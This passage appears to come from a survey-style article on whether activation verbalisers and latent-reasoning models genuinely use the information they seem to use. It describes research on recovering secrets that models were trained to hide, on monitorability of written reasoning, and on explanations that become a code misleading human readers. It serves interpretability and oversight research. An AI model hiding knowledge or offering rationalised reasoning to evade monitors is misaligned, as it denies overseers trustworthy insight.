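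Limiting the size of the plan helps a little. In another experiment, Viteri and colleagues had their model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article and write at most 50 tokens, from which it had to predict the article's next 100. Those 50 tokens couldn't contain the whole passage. But the essential content of a maths problem is much shorter. A plan for the apple problem could leave all the arithmetic to the generator by giving only "3 × 4 − 2", and a limit tight enough to exclude that would leave the planner almost no room for a worked solution.

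## Testing whether models that describe activations read them

Activation verbalisation uses one language model, the verbaliser, to describe the activations of another, the target. Researchers run the target on some text, copy its activations (the vectors it computes), and insert them into the verbaliser along with a question. The verbaliser is in much the same position as a generator with a plan, because it is also a capable language model and could write a correct answer that the vectors don't contain.

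Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this happens. They use "privileged information" to mean what a researcher can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by reading its input or prompting it.

### A baseline that receives only the text

Li and colleagues tested two methods. Patchscopes copies the vector for the last token into each layer in turn of a verbaliser with no special training. They counted its answer as correct if any of the resulting outputs contained the correct answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the vectors for every token into a verbaliser specially trained to answer questions about activations. In the main tests, the target and the verbaliser were versions of the same model.

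The questions came from a benchmark used in earlier work on verbalisation. They ask for six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the target's input text and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
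|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token (LIT) | 64 | 61 |
| Activation for one token (Patchscopes) | 38 | 27 |
| Only the text | 64 | 68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. Patchscopes was also unstable. Its average on the Llama test rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues reran the test with the computations in a different order.

One of the benchmark's inputs is a fragment of text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, paired with a question about the official currency. The target may recall "New Zealand dollar" while it processes the fragment, so that its activations encode the answer and the verbaliser only has to read it out. Or the activations may encode only "New Zealand", and the verbaliser may supply "dollar" from its own parameters. Both routes produce the same answer and get the same score. Because the verbaliser is a version of the target, it has nearly all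 of the target's knowledge, and the two routes would lead to different answers on few of the benchmark's questions. The baseline shows that the second route is enough to score 64%, so LIT's tie with the baseline would be expected whether or not LIT read any answers from the activations.

LIT never received the text, so it must have got "New Zealand" from the activations. The tie therefore doesn't show that LIT ignored them, but the benchmark can't show whether LIT also got the dollar from them.

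Li and colleagues checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for the second route to work. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations at one layer. When this model received the vectors for every token, its reconstructions were almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that received only the reconstructed text and the question averaged 64%, compared with 61% for LIT at the same layer. LIT still scored higher on the two kinds of question about athletes, so recovering the text may not explain all of its answers.

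The wording of the question can also override the activations. When one version of the currency question tentatively suggested the forint, LIT corrected it to the New Zealand dollar, but when another version insisted on a wrong currency, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### Facts that only the target knows

A stronger test gives the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacks. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. They took the activations while the target processed "My name is" followed by the person's name, so the answers weren't in the text.

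They made three versions of the data. In the original, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both names and facts are made up, with people from Veloria who play Zephyrball. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent, first for country and then for favourite sport.

| Version | Only the text | Patchscopes | LIT |
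|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 / 22 | 17 / 40 | 72 / 29 |
| Shuffled | 2 / 3 | 9 / 24 | 3 / 8 |
| Fantasy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Beating a text-only baseline isn't enough to show that an answer came from the activations. On the original version, LIT named twice as many countries as the baseline with Llama. With Ministral, LIT named 100% and the baseline 3%. But on the shuffled version, LIT's score for countries fell to 3% with Llama and 1% with Ministral. The baseline had scored low on the original version because it often refused or gave long answers, and only the first 20 tokens counted.

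When Li and colleagues also marked LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original facts, 94% of the countries were right. The target had learned that Aziz comes from France, but the verbaliser evidently recovered his name from the activations and answered Pakistan. A knowledge mismatch is a better test because the answer depends on which model's knowledge the verbaliser uses. It should write "France" if it reads the target's knowledge and "Pakistan" if it relies on its own.

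Patchscopes scored 24% for sport on the shuffled version, an apparent exception that repeated guessing could largely explain. Patchscopes gets one attempt for each of the verbaliser's layers, and there are few popular sports to guess from. A text-only model with the same number of attempts scored 19%.

### What the zeros leave open

On the fantasy version, both methods scored zero for all six kinds of fact. The target had learned the facts, since it correctly completed prompts such as "[name] is from" between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. But unlike those prompts, "My name is" doesn't require the target to recall the fact, so the target may not have recalled anyone's country at that point. In that case, the activations contained no country for the verbaliser to read.

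As a partial check, Li and colleagues later made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each kind of fact. They trained a simple probe on activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. The probe was right between 18% and 38% of the time, while a random guess among ten values would be right 10% of the time. The activations probably contained some of the facts, but not reliably.

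In the same experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on part of the fantasy world as well. LIT then averaged 24% over the six kinds of fact, for people left out of that training. When they gave this verbaliser activations from an ordinary Llama that hadn't been trained on the fantasy world, it averaged 27%. The two tests may not have used the same people, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the verbaliser did no better when the target had been trained on the facts, which suggests that it had learned the lists of possible answers and was choosing from them. This explanation is simpler than Li and colleagues' conclusion that a verbaliser may need the same training data as its target.

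One of their experiments does show some reading. The target had learned the shuffled facts, and it processed a description of a person that ended with "Their name is". The verbaliser had learned only the original facts, so it would have named somebody else if it had relied on them. It still gave part of the correct name up to 14% of the time when the activations came from the last layers, though it never gave the full name. Li and colleagues attribute this to the target being about to write the first name. Verbalisers may therefore read a word that the target is ready to produce more easily than a fact it has only stored.

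### Oracles that recover secrets

The developers of newer verbalisers claim real access to what a target model knows. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples, which include questions about a model's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that require predicting the words before or after the activations.

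The paper's best evidence comes from a guessing game called Taboo. The test used 20 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle learned only from activations of the original Gemma, and the test prompts didn't mention the secret words. It named the right word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method for interpreting activations did so 4% of the time. An oracle that didn't read the activations could hardly have guessed "moon" for one model and "cloud" for another.

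A verbaliser sometimes passes this knowledge-mismatch test, so the zeros on the fantasy data don't show that verbalisers can never report information that only the target has. The secret word may be unusually easy to read, though. A model trained to steer conversations towards "moon" may represent the word almost all the time, whereas a model needs to represent a person's favourite food only when someone asks about it. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this difference by making 90% of the training data ordinary conversation. They also report that oracles can recover biographical facts that the target learned in training, which is closer to what Li and colleagues tested.

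Their higher score of 59%, on a different task, is weaker evidence. In that task, the target's prompt contained a secret instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. An oracle that recovered the encoded text could in principle have decoded it itself, without reading the target's interpretation.

They had a better control for another task, in which the target models had learned to give bad advice about money, health or extreme sports. They ran the original and retrained models on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle only the difference between their activations. Subtracting removes much of what the prompt contributes to both, so the difference mostly reflects the training. The oracle could often tell what kind of advice the model had learned to give, about as well as an existing method designed for such comparisons.

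### Recovering the text instead of the thought

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes come from text inversion, in which the oracle works out the words near an activation and answers from them. Li and colleagues had shown with their reconstructions that this was possible. The oracle can also sometimes answer from its own abilities.

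Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to write training questions that text inversion wouldn't solve. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The oracle receives activations only from the first part, and the question is supposed to be hard to answer from its text alone. Replacing an older set of questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

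They also compared an oracle with a text-only baseline, which was the same model given the full text without activations. The questions included why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50, and the second score was higher than the baseline's. Some of this lead may come from the oracle's training in answering such questions, which the baseline didn't have. A fairer baseline would receive the same training on text.

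Low scores can be misleading as well. On a test for flattery in a target's reasoning, one oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was higher for a flattering example than for an honest one about 83% of the time. It had picked up a good deal of information that its answers didn't show. (That information could still have come from the text.)

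Bauer and colleagues found that repeated sampling helps filter out invented answers. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases met that threshold.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) added a second model that tries to reconstruct the original activation from the description. The two models train together, and the verbaliser earns more reward the closer the reconstruction is. This method needs no questions with known answers. The researchers acknowledge that a model with the full input text would probably do well on all their benchmarks. They use the benchmarks only to compare one such verbaliser with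 another.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by starting some verbalisers from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After training, activations could be reconstructed from their descriptions nearly as well as from those of normally trained verbalisers, even though 99.3% of their statements were implausible. The descriptions had apparently become a code that the reconstructing model could use but that would mislead a human reader.

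Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that resembles the apple problem. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it could have recovered the numbers in the sum and added them itself. The researchers therefore used a separate method to trace which internal features influenced the answer, and found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model read the question.

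They also edited descriptions to see whether the target's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the target's activations. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings. This is good evidence that the second model can turn words into vectors that affect the target, but weaker evidence that the verbaliser read "rabbit" from the activation. The verbaliser could have recovered the line about grabbing a carrot and guessed the rhyme.

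*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control for questions the target might answer if asked. One of the paper's tasks is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers ask the target each question in 32 phrasings to check that it doesn't readily state the answer. This is stricter than a text-only baseline with a single phrasing, which might fail only because that phrasing was unlucky.

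### Using these controls on a decoupled model

The text-only baseline also works for a generator that receives the question as well as the plan. Researchers could train a model of the same size on the questions alone and compare its score with the full system's. If the scores were close, the full system's score would be no evidence that the generator uses the plan.

The Mono-Talker never receives the question, but the reconstruction test could replace the baseline. Researchers would try to recover the question from the plan, then give the recovered question to a model of the Talker's size, trained on the same kind of problems. If that model solved the problems, the Talker might be able to solve them too. If it failed despite accurate reconstructions, the planner had probably done some of the reasoning that the small model couldn't.

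A knowledge mismatch would need more care because Liu and Chen train the Talker on text after the Reasoner is finished. Any invented facts in that text would end up in the Talker's parameters too, so researchers would have to freeze the Talker before teaching the facts to the Reasoner. If the Talker then wrote that someone comes from Veloria, it could only have got this from the plan. If it didn't, the reason might be that the new training had changed the Reasoner's vectors too much for the Talker to read them.

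Facts are also easier to separate than arithmetic, because both modules may be able to multiply 3 by 4. Researchers could train only the planner on the fact that an invented kind of box holds four apples, then ask how many apples are left in three such boxes after someone eats two apples. An answer of 10 would show that the plan supplied the 4, but the generator could still have done the arithmetic.

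Most of these verbalisers are versions of the model they describe, whereas a Talker has its own parameters. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Ministral verbaliser did badly on Llama's activations, and with LIT it scored at most 20% on any kind of fact. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results with adapters that connect one verbaliser to several families of models, so the earlier failure was probably due to training. A Talker trains on its planner's vectors from the start, so its separate parameters shouldn't prevent it from reading them.

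The larger difference is that a verbaliser is added to a finished model. The target can still write its own answers, so Li and colleagues could ask it where someone came from and compare its answer with the verbaliser's. Because a planner can't write, researchers need probes or the very generator they are testing to find out what its output encodes.

The same behaviour also has different consequences in the two systems. If a verbaliser adds "Paris" when describing a vector that encodes only "capital of France", its description is false, but the target model is unaffected. A Talker that adds "Paris" completes the system's answer correctly, which isn't a fault to a developer who cares only about accuracy.

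## Corrupting the reasoning of a model that also writes the answer

Most language models that reason before they answer have no separate planner. The same parameters produce the reasoning and then the answer, usually with the question still in the context, so the model can redo any step of the reasoning while it answers. But nobody knows how much a Talker that learned only to turn vectors into text could work out for itself. Single models are a useful comparison because they can certainly reason while answering, so researchers only have to find out when they do.

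Written reasoning is also much easier to edit than a plan, because researchers can find the sentence that states the conclusion and change only that.

### Telling the model that 12 apples are left

Suppose a model has written that three boxes of four apples make 12 and that someone then ate two. Researchers make the reasoning end with "so 12 apples are left", although the question and the steps still lead to 10. The answering stage will write 12 if it only reads out the conclusion, and 10 if it works out the answer from the steps or the question.

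The earlier tests with noise, swaps and substituted facts changed both the conclusion and the information behind it. Editing only the conclusion makes it inconsistent with everything else the model can read.

An answer of 12 shows that on that occasion the model read out what was already written, but the model may still be able to do the subtraction and get 10.

### Conclusions with and without reasons

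Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, ran this kind of test on models that write a long thinking draft before they answer. In the draft, the model tries out approaches and corrects itself. The answer that follows usually includes a short explanation. The researchers changed how the draft ended and had the model continue from there.

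Two alterations corrupt the model's reasoning. The direct alteration adds a sentence that begins "But after considering all this, I think" and names a wrong option without giving a reason. In the plausible alteration, another language model (GPT-4o mini) writes a short argument that leads to the wrong option.

The direct alteration is closer to the apple example. A plausible alteration changes the steps as well as the conclusion. If the new passage argued that the two eaten apples came from a different bowl, a model that reasoned carefully from the draft might also answer 12, so its answer wouldn't show whether it had reasoned or only read out the draft's conclusion.

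Xiong and colleagues scored the results with two measures:

reliance = 1[M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅)]

consistency = 1[ANS(M(x, T′)) = ANS(T′)]

Here x is the question, T′ is the altered draft and M is the model. G is the explanation the model writes before its final answer, and ∅ means that it has to answer without an explanation. ANS extracts the answer from a text, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Draft reliance is the share of cases in which explaining first makes no difference to the answer. Draft-answer consistency is the share in which the model gives the answer stated in the altered draft.

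A model that answers 12 to the apple problem, both immediately and after an explanation, scores 1 for both reliance and consistency. If it answers 12 immediately but 10 after an explanation, it scores 0 for reliance, and it did the subtraction in the explanation. A model that answers 10 both ways scores 1 for reliance and 0 for consistency. The name "draft reliance" is misleading here, because a model that ignored the draft and solved the problem from the question would score 1.

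### Results for six models

The questions were the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 88 MMLU questions about global facts, which mostly test recall. Each question has four options. The four models whose names begin with R1 are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. QwQ and OR1 were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers. Xiong and colleagues gave every model the same drafts, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The table shows percentages averaged over both kinds of alteration, and consistency is also averaged over both ways of answering.

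| Model | GPQA reliance | GPQA consistency | MMLU reliance | MMLU consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 48.7 | 39.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| R1-8B | 68.2 | 43.5 | 78.4 | 57.3 |
| R1-14B | 71.2 | 46.4 | 93.1 | 64.6 |
| R1-32B | 67.1 | 40.8 | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 | 19.5 | 85.6 | 13.4 |
| OR1-32B | 66.8 | 29.9 | 78.1 | 49.6 |

QwQ shows why the two measures have to be read together. On GPQA it has the highest reliance and the lowest consistency, so it usually gave the same answer with or without an explanation, and that answer usually differed from the one in the altered draft. Its consistency is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

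The separate GPQA scores for consistency show what the explanation contributes.

| Model | Direct, after explaining | Direct, at once | Plausible, after explaining | Plausible, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 23.1 | 76.8 | 19.7 | 39.1 |
| R1-8B | 41.5 | 71.9 | 27.2 | 33.5 |
| R1-14B | 24.3 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 60.2 |
| R1-32B | 17.4 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 17.3 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
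| OR1-32B | 14.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 53.6 |

R1-7B gave the false answer 77% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but only 23% of the time when it could explain first. The question and the draft were the same in both conditions, so writing the explanation must have changed its answers. The explanations averaged about 500 tokens, which is long enough to work through a problem again. This is good evidence that the model reasons independently in the answering stage.

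Xiong and colleagues conclude that models follow the draft more closely when they answer immediately than when they explain first. That holds in 11 of the 12 comparisons on GPQA, but in only six of the 12 on MMLU. The exceptions on MMLU are differences of about one to seven points on a small set of questions, so some may be due to chance. Explaining first may also matter less on MMLU because some models hardly explain there. R1-14B wrote an average of 14 tokens on MMLU, compared with 214 on GPQA.

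One of QwQ's answers to an MMLU question about Tunisia shows that new reasoning can be poor. The altered draft ended with option B, 39%. When QwQ had to answer at once, it chose B and then wrote a justification dismissing the other options. When it could explain first, it cited a Pew Research Center survey, rejected "39% or higher" as inconsistent with the data, and chose A, 24%. The claim about the survey came from the model's stored knowledge or was perhaps invented, and QwQ based its answer on that claim instead of the draft.

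The larger models were less likely to accept a bare statement. After explaining, R1-32B accepted 17% of the direct alterations and 43% of the plausible ones, while the two smallest models accepted more of the direct ones. A larger model may check whether a conclusion has support before repeating it.

Rejecting the false answer doesn't always require reasoning, though. In the direct alteration, Xiong and colleagues added the false answer after the draft's own conclusion and left that conclusion in place. In the apple problem, the draft would read "so 10 are left", followed by "I think the answer is 12". A model could answer 10 by copying the earlier sentence, which would still be readout, only from a different part of the draft. This could explain why R1-14B rejected 41% of the bare false conclusions on MMLU while writing almost nothing of its own. Removing the original answer wherever it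 appeared would have made the test stricter.

The source of the draft also affects the results. On GPQA, R1-14B's average consistency rose from 46% to 59% when it worked from its own drafts, but its reliance barely changed. A decoupled generator always receives plans from the planner it trained with, so its situation is closer to that of a model working from its own drafts.

### What reinforcement learning changed

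OR1 is R1-32B with further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two gives some idea of its effect. OR1's consistency was about 11 points lower than R1-32B's on GPQA and 32 points lower on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own computation in the answering stage and makes it less responsive to the draft. One pair of models isn't enough to establish this in general, but QwQ's low scores are consistent with it.

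*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two smaller models through reinforcement learning on maths, code, science and instruction-following. It mainly measured monitorability, how reliably another model can tell from the written reasoning whether a misleading hint influenced the answer. Monitorability often rose early in training, mostly in the first 300 of 800 steps, though the size of the gain depended on the training data.

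To check this measure, they repeated the altered-conclusion test on five sets of questions. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability also tended to score higher on reliance and consistency. For the other model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the measures agreed on maths problems but less well on general questions. The researchers published the reliance and consistency scores only as plots, so there are no exact rates to compare with the earlier ones.

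The researchers also measured where the models' attention went. In versions with higher monitorability, the models attended more to the prompt when writing both the reasoning and the answer, and often attended less to the reasoning when writing the answer. We would expect this pattern from a model that takes "three boxes of four" from the question and solves the apple problem again. They warn that the reasoning could then be a believable rationalisation instead of the cause of the answer.

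But attention is weak evidence on this point because it shows where a model takes in information, not what the information is or whether it changes the answer. The hints in the main test were also part of the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt might score well for that reason alone. The altered-conclusion test avoids this second problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

### Coconut and CODI

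Some single models reason in vectors instead of words. Coconut, for example, feeds its hidden state back in as input for a fixed number of steps. Its training starts with written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them with latent ones.

CODI also gives the model a fixed number of latent steps before the answer. It trains the model to answer correctly and to match, at chosen points, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words.

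In both systems, the latent vectors take the place of the plan, but the answering stage can still read the question.

### Another question's latent vectors

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, to reason either in words or in five Coconut vectors. They then swapped the words or vectors between MMLU questions, so that the models answered each question with the reasoning from a different one. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, and the percentage of answers that changed.

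| Model | Words: accuracy | Words: answers changed | Vectors: accuracy | Vectors: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

(The first score for Llama 2 is identical to Qwen's and far above Llama 2's own score with vectors, so it may be a copying error.)

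When given the written reasoning from another question, two of the models fell to about 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Reading out the other question's answer letter would give the same score, because that letter would be right about a quarter of the time. When given the vectors from another question, no model lost more than 3.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent vectors are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere. The near-zero content effect supports this for MMLU. But between 8% and 23% of answers changed, so the vectors had some influence, although accuracy barely fell. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run the model without the vectors, so their presence could have mattered even if their content didn't.

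The result is also limited because the models learned to use latent vectors on logic problems but were tested on exam questions. They may never have learned to put anything useful about an exam question into those vectors. Swapping vectors between ProntoQA problems would have tested the models on the task they were trained on.

In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model relied on shortcuts. They trained a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions in which about 75% of the correct answers were option C, then tested it on a balanced set. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

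A similar experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In training, each question followed a passage that contained plenty of information related to the correct answer but not the answer itself. The trained model scored close to 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

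The first model had clearly learned to answer from the passage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the latent vectors, because the share of errors that followed a misleading passage rose from 20% after the first round of training to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced the vectors. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the biased data. They didn't train a comparison model that kept reasoning in words for the same number of rounds, so either change could have caused the rise. The answering stage could also use the passage directly from the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the shortcut passed through the vectors.

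### Removing one latent step

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced a single latent step with zeros, let the model recompute the later steps, and counted how often the final answer changed. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested verbalisers.) They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with six latent steps.

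On GSM8K, this flip rate reached 10% to 20% or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut models generally changed their answers more often than CODI models, and stronger base models changed theirs less often. The effect also varied by step, and in several cases the middle steps mattered most.

Replacing values with zeros can exaggerate an effect, so Li and colleagues also tried averages and several kinds of noise on the Llama version of CODI. The pattern across the steps stayed much the same, though the milder replacements usually changed fewer answers. They still caution that zeros may be off-distribution.

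A flip rate also differs from a loss of accuracy because it counts answers that change from wrong to right. Removing one step may understate how much the model depends on all six. Later steps can take the numbers from the question again, and Li and colleagues found that early steps often affect late ones without going through the steps between. In the apple problem, deleting the step that represents 12 might do little harm if the next one can multiply 3 by 4 again.

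They also stopped the latent steps early and had the model answer from the steps completed so far. On CommonsenseQA, the first few steps were enough for most of the questions that a model ever answered correctly. On GSM8K, the number of solved questions often kept rising up to the sixth step. A question counts as solved from the first step at which the model answers it correctly, even if the model gets it wrong at a later step, so the count can never fall and some of the rise may be luck. Still, the difference between the two tasks suggests that the models use the latent steps more for arithmetic than for everyday knowledge.

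### Deleting, steering and transplanting

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are much more positive about latent vectors than Zhang and colleagues, describing them as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. They studied Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six latent vectors. Their interventions gave the following results, though the published table doesn't specify the model or the task.

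| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Delete all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Delete all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one from a similar solved problem | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more probable | 24.1% |
| Transplant all the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

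Chang and colleagues interpret the latent transplant as successfully transferring a reasoning plan. They cite a "directional" score of 48.3%, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning, but don't define the score. If it is the share of cases in which the model moved towards the other problem's answer, 48.3% is close to the 50% expected by chance. The transplant changed only one answer in 40, which fits much better with a model whose answers don't depend on which problem the vectors came from. Deleting the vectors changed about four times as many answers, so having realistic vectors seems to matter more than having vectors from the right problem.

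The two targeted edits show that an early vector can affect the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the vector normally carries the reasoning. The second edit is the small change to the vector calculated to most increase the probability of the correct answer, and such a change may exist even for a vector that the model hardly uses. The edit could also work through the kind of hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues described.

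Chang and colleagues also adjusted the vectors to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, the best adjustment raised the Coconut version of Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 52.2%. That is a small gain for vectors that are supposed to control the reasoning, although an adjustment can only help on problems the model would otherwise get wrong.

Their evidence that the vectors contain reasoning is better. A simple linear map could convert latent vectors into something close to the hidden states of a model that reasons in words, and the token that a latent vector most strongly indicated matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time. The vectors therefore reflect the steps of the problem, but transplanting vectors from another problem barely changes the answer, which resembles the signalling without listening that Lowe and colleagues found.

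The 95% for written reasoning doesn't prove that the answering stage only reads out. As with any swap, a model that did its own arithmetic on the transplanted numbers would also give a different answer. When Xiong and colleagues changed only how the draft ended, their models followed the new conclusion in fewer than half of the GPQA cases on average. The models and tasks were different, but the comparison shows how much a whole-trace swap can overstate readout.

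### Why the three studies disagree

The three studies differ more in their interpretations than in their numbers. Zhang and colleagues call the vectors placeholders because swapping them did little harm. Chang and colleagues call them faithful, although their swap changed even fewer answers. The clearest difference in the results is between these two swaps and the larger effects that Li and colleagues found on GSM8K.

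The type of intervention explains part of this. A transplant leaves the model with realistic vectors, while zeroing or deleting them does not. In Chang and colleagues' table, the transplant changed 2.5% of answers and deletion changed 10.7%. If zeroing disrupts the model as well as removing information, the flip rates on GSM8K overstate how much the content of each step matters.

The choice of task probably explains some of the remaining difference. Li and colleagues used the same intervention on arithmetic and everyday knowledge and found larger effects on arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues swapped vectors only on MMLU, where a model can answer many questions by recalling a fact.

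Larger models may also depend less on the vectors. Li and colleagues saw flip rates fall as the base model got stronger, and the models in the swap experiment were larger than any of theirs. Model size could also explain the earlier experiment, in which noise lowered Coconut's GSM8K score from 34% to about 20%. Zhang and colleagues also got 34% when they reproduced Coconut with GPT-2, so the noise test may have used that small model, which is less able to do the arithmetic without its latent steps.

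No one has varied the intervention, the task and the model separately, so these explanations remain tentative. Swapping and deleting the vectors in the same GSM8K models, at several sizes, would show how much the type of intervention and the model's size each matter. None of the three studies hid the question from the answering stage, so a small effect could mean either that the vectors contain little information or that the model can answer without them.

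## Why depending on the plan does not rule out reasoning by the generator

Suppose a planner only encodes the question as vectors, and the generator learns to solve problems from that encoding. For the apple problem, the planner passes on the numbers 3, 4 and 2 and what happens to them, and the generator multiplies, subtracts and writes 10. This generator does all the reasoning, but it still depends completely on the plan because it has no other information about the question.

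The table compares this system with one whose planner computes the 10 and whose generator only reads it out. Neither generator receives the question. The pear plan is for the problem with five bags of six pears and one pear eaten.

| Test | Planner copies, generator solves | Planner solves, generator reads out |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the question from the generator | 10 | 10 |
| Replace the plan with noise | Gibberish | Gibberish |
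| Replace the plan with the pear plan | 29 | 29 |

The outcomes match because both systems compute the same thing overall. If f is what the planner does and g is what the generator does, then

answer = g(f(Q))

In one system, the planner f copies the question and the generator g solves it, while in the other, f solves the question and g puts the result into words. If the plan is replaced with the plan for another question Q′, both systems output g(f(Q′)), which is the right answer to Q′. Both generators fail on noise because f never produces it. A planner that computed 12 and left the subtraction to the generator would give the same three results.

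How likely a planner is to just copy the question depends on how it is trained. Liu and Chen's Reasoner has to predict vectors for the text that comes next, which pushes it to go beyond the question. PLaT's joint training does not directly push its Planner to do this.

### Four tests that could separate the two systems

To tell the systems apart, researchers have to interfere with the planning itself, change part of a plan, or limit what the generator can do.

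| Test | Planner copies, generator solves | Planner solves, generator reads out |
|---|---|---|
| Give the generator the encoded question with no planning done on it | 10 | No correct answer |
| Stop the planner early | 10 | Wrong or incomplete answer |
| Change the conclusion in the plan from 10 to 12 | The plan has no 10 to change | 12 |
| Use a generator too simple to do the arithmetic | No correct answer | 10 |

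These are predictions for idealised systems, and the published evidence is messier.

### Skipping the planner

The first test in the table is a planner bypass. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) reports this kind of comparison on a system of small networks that solves puzzles and produces no text. An encoder turns the problem into a vector. The planner then adjusts a short sequence of vectors in many small steps to lower a learned score, called the energy. The decoder reads only the last vector and gives the answer. For the bypass, the decoder reads the encoder's vector instead.

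In the logic task, the system has to set five variables to true or false so that 3 to 10 conditions all hold. It scored about 95% when the decoder read the encoded problem directly and about 56% when it read the planner's output. A comparison system that never had a planner did about as well as direct decoding. The planner was therefore unnecessary for this task, and using it lowered the score.

With the planner bypassed, the decoder answered well from an encoded problem, which resembles the case of the copying planner. The bypass shows that the system doesn't need its planner, but not that the decoder does the reasoning. The encoder is trained together with the decoder and could do much of the solving before any planning starts.

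The scores are hard to interpret. Johansson defines them as the share of conditions satisfied. Each condition involves three variables and fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so random guessing would satisfy 87.5% of conditions on average. By that definition, 95% is only slightly better than guessing and 56% is much worse. If the score is instead the share of puzzles with every condition satisfied, guessing would get roughly 45%, and both scores would be above chance, which is more plausible.

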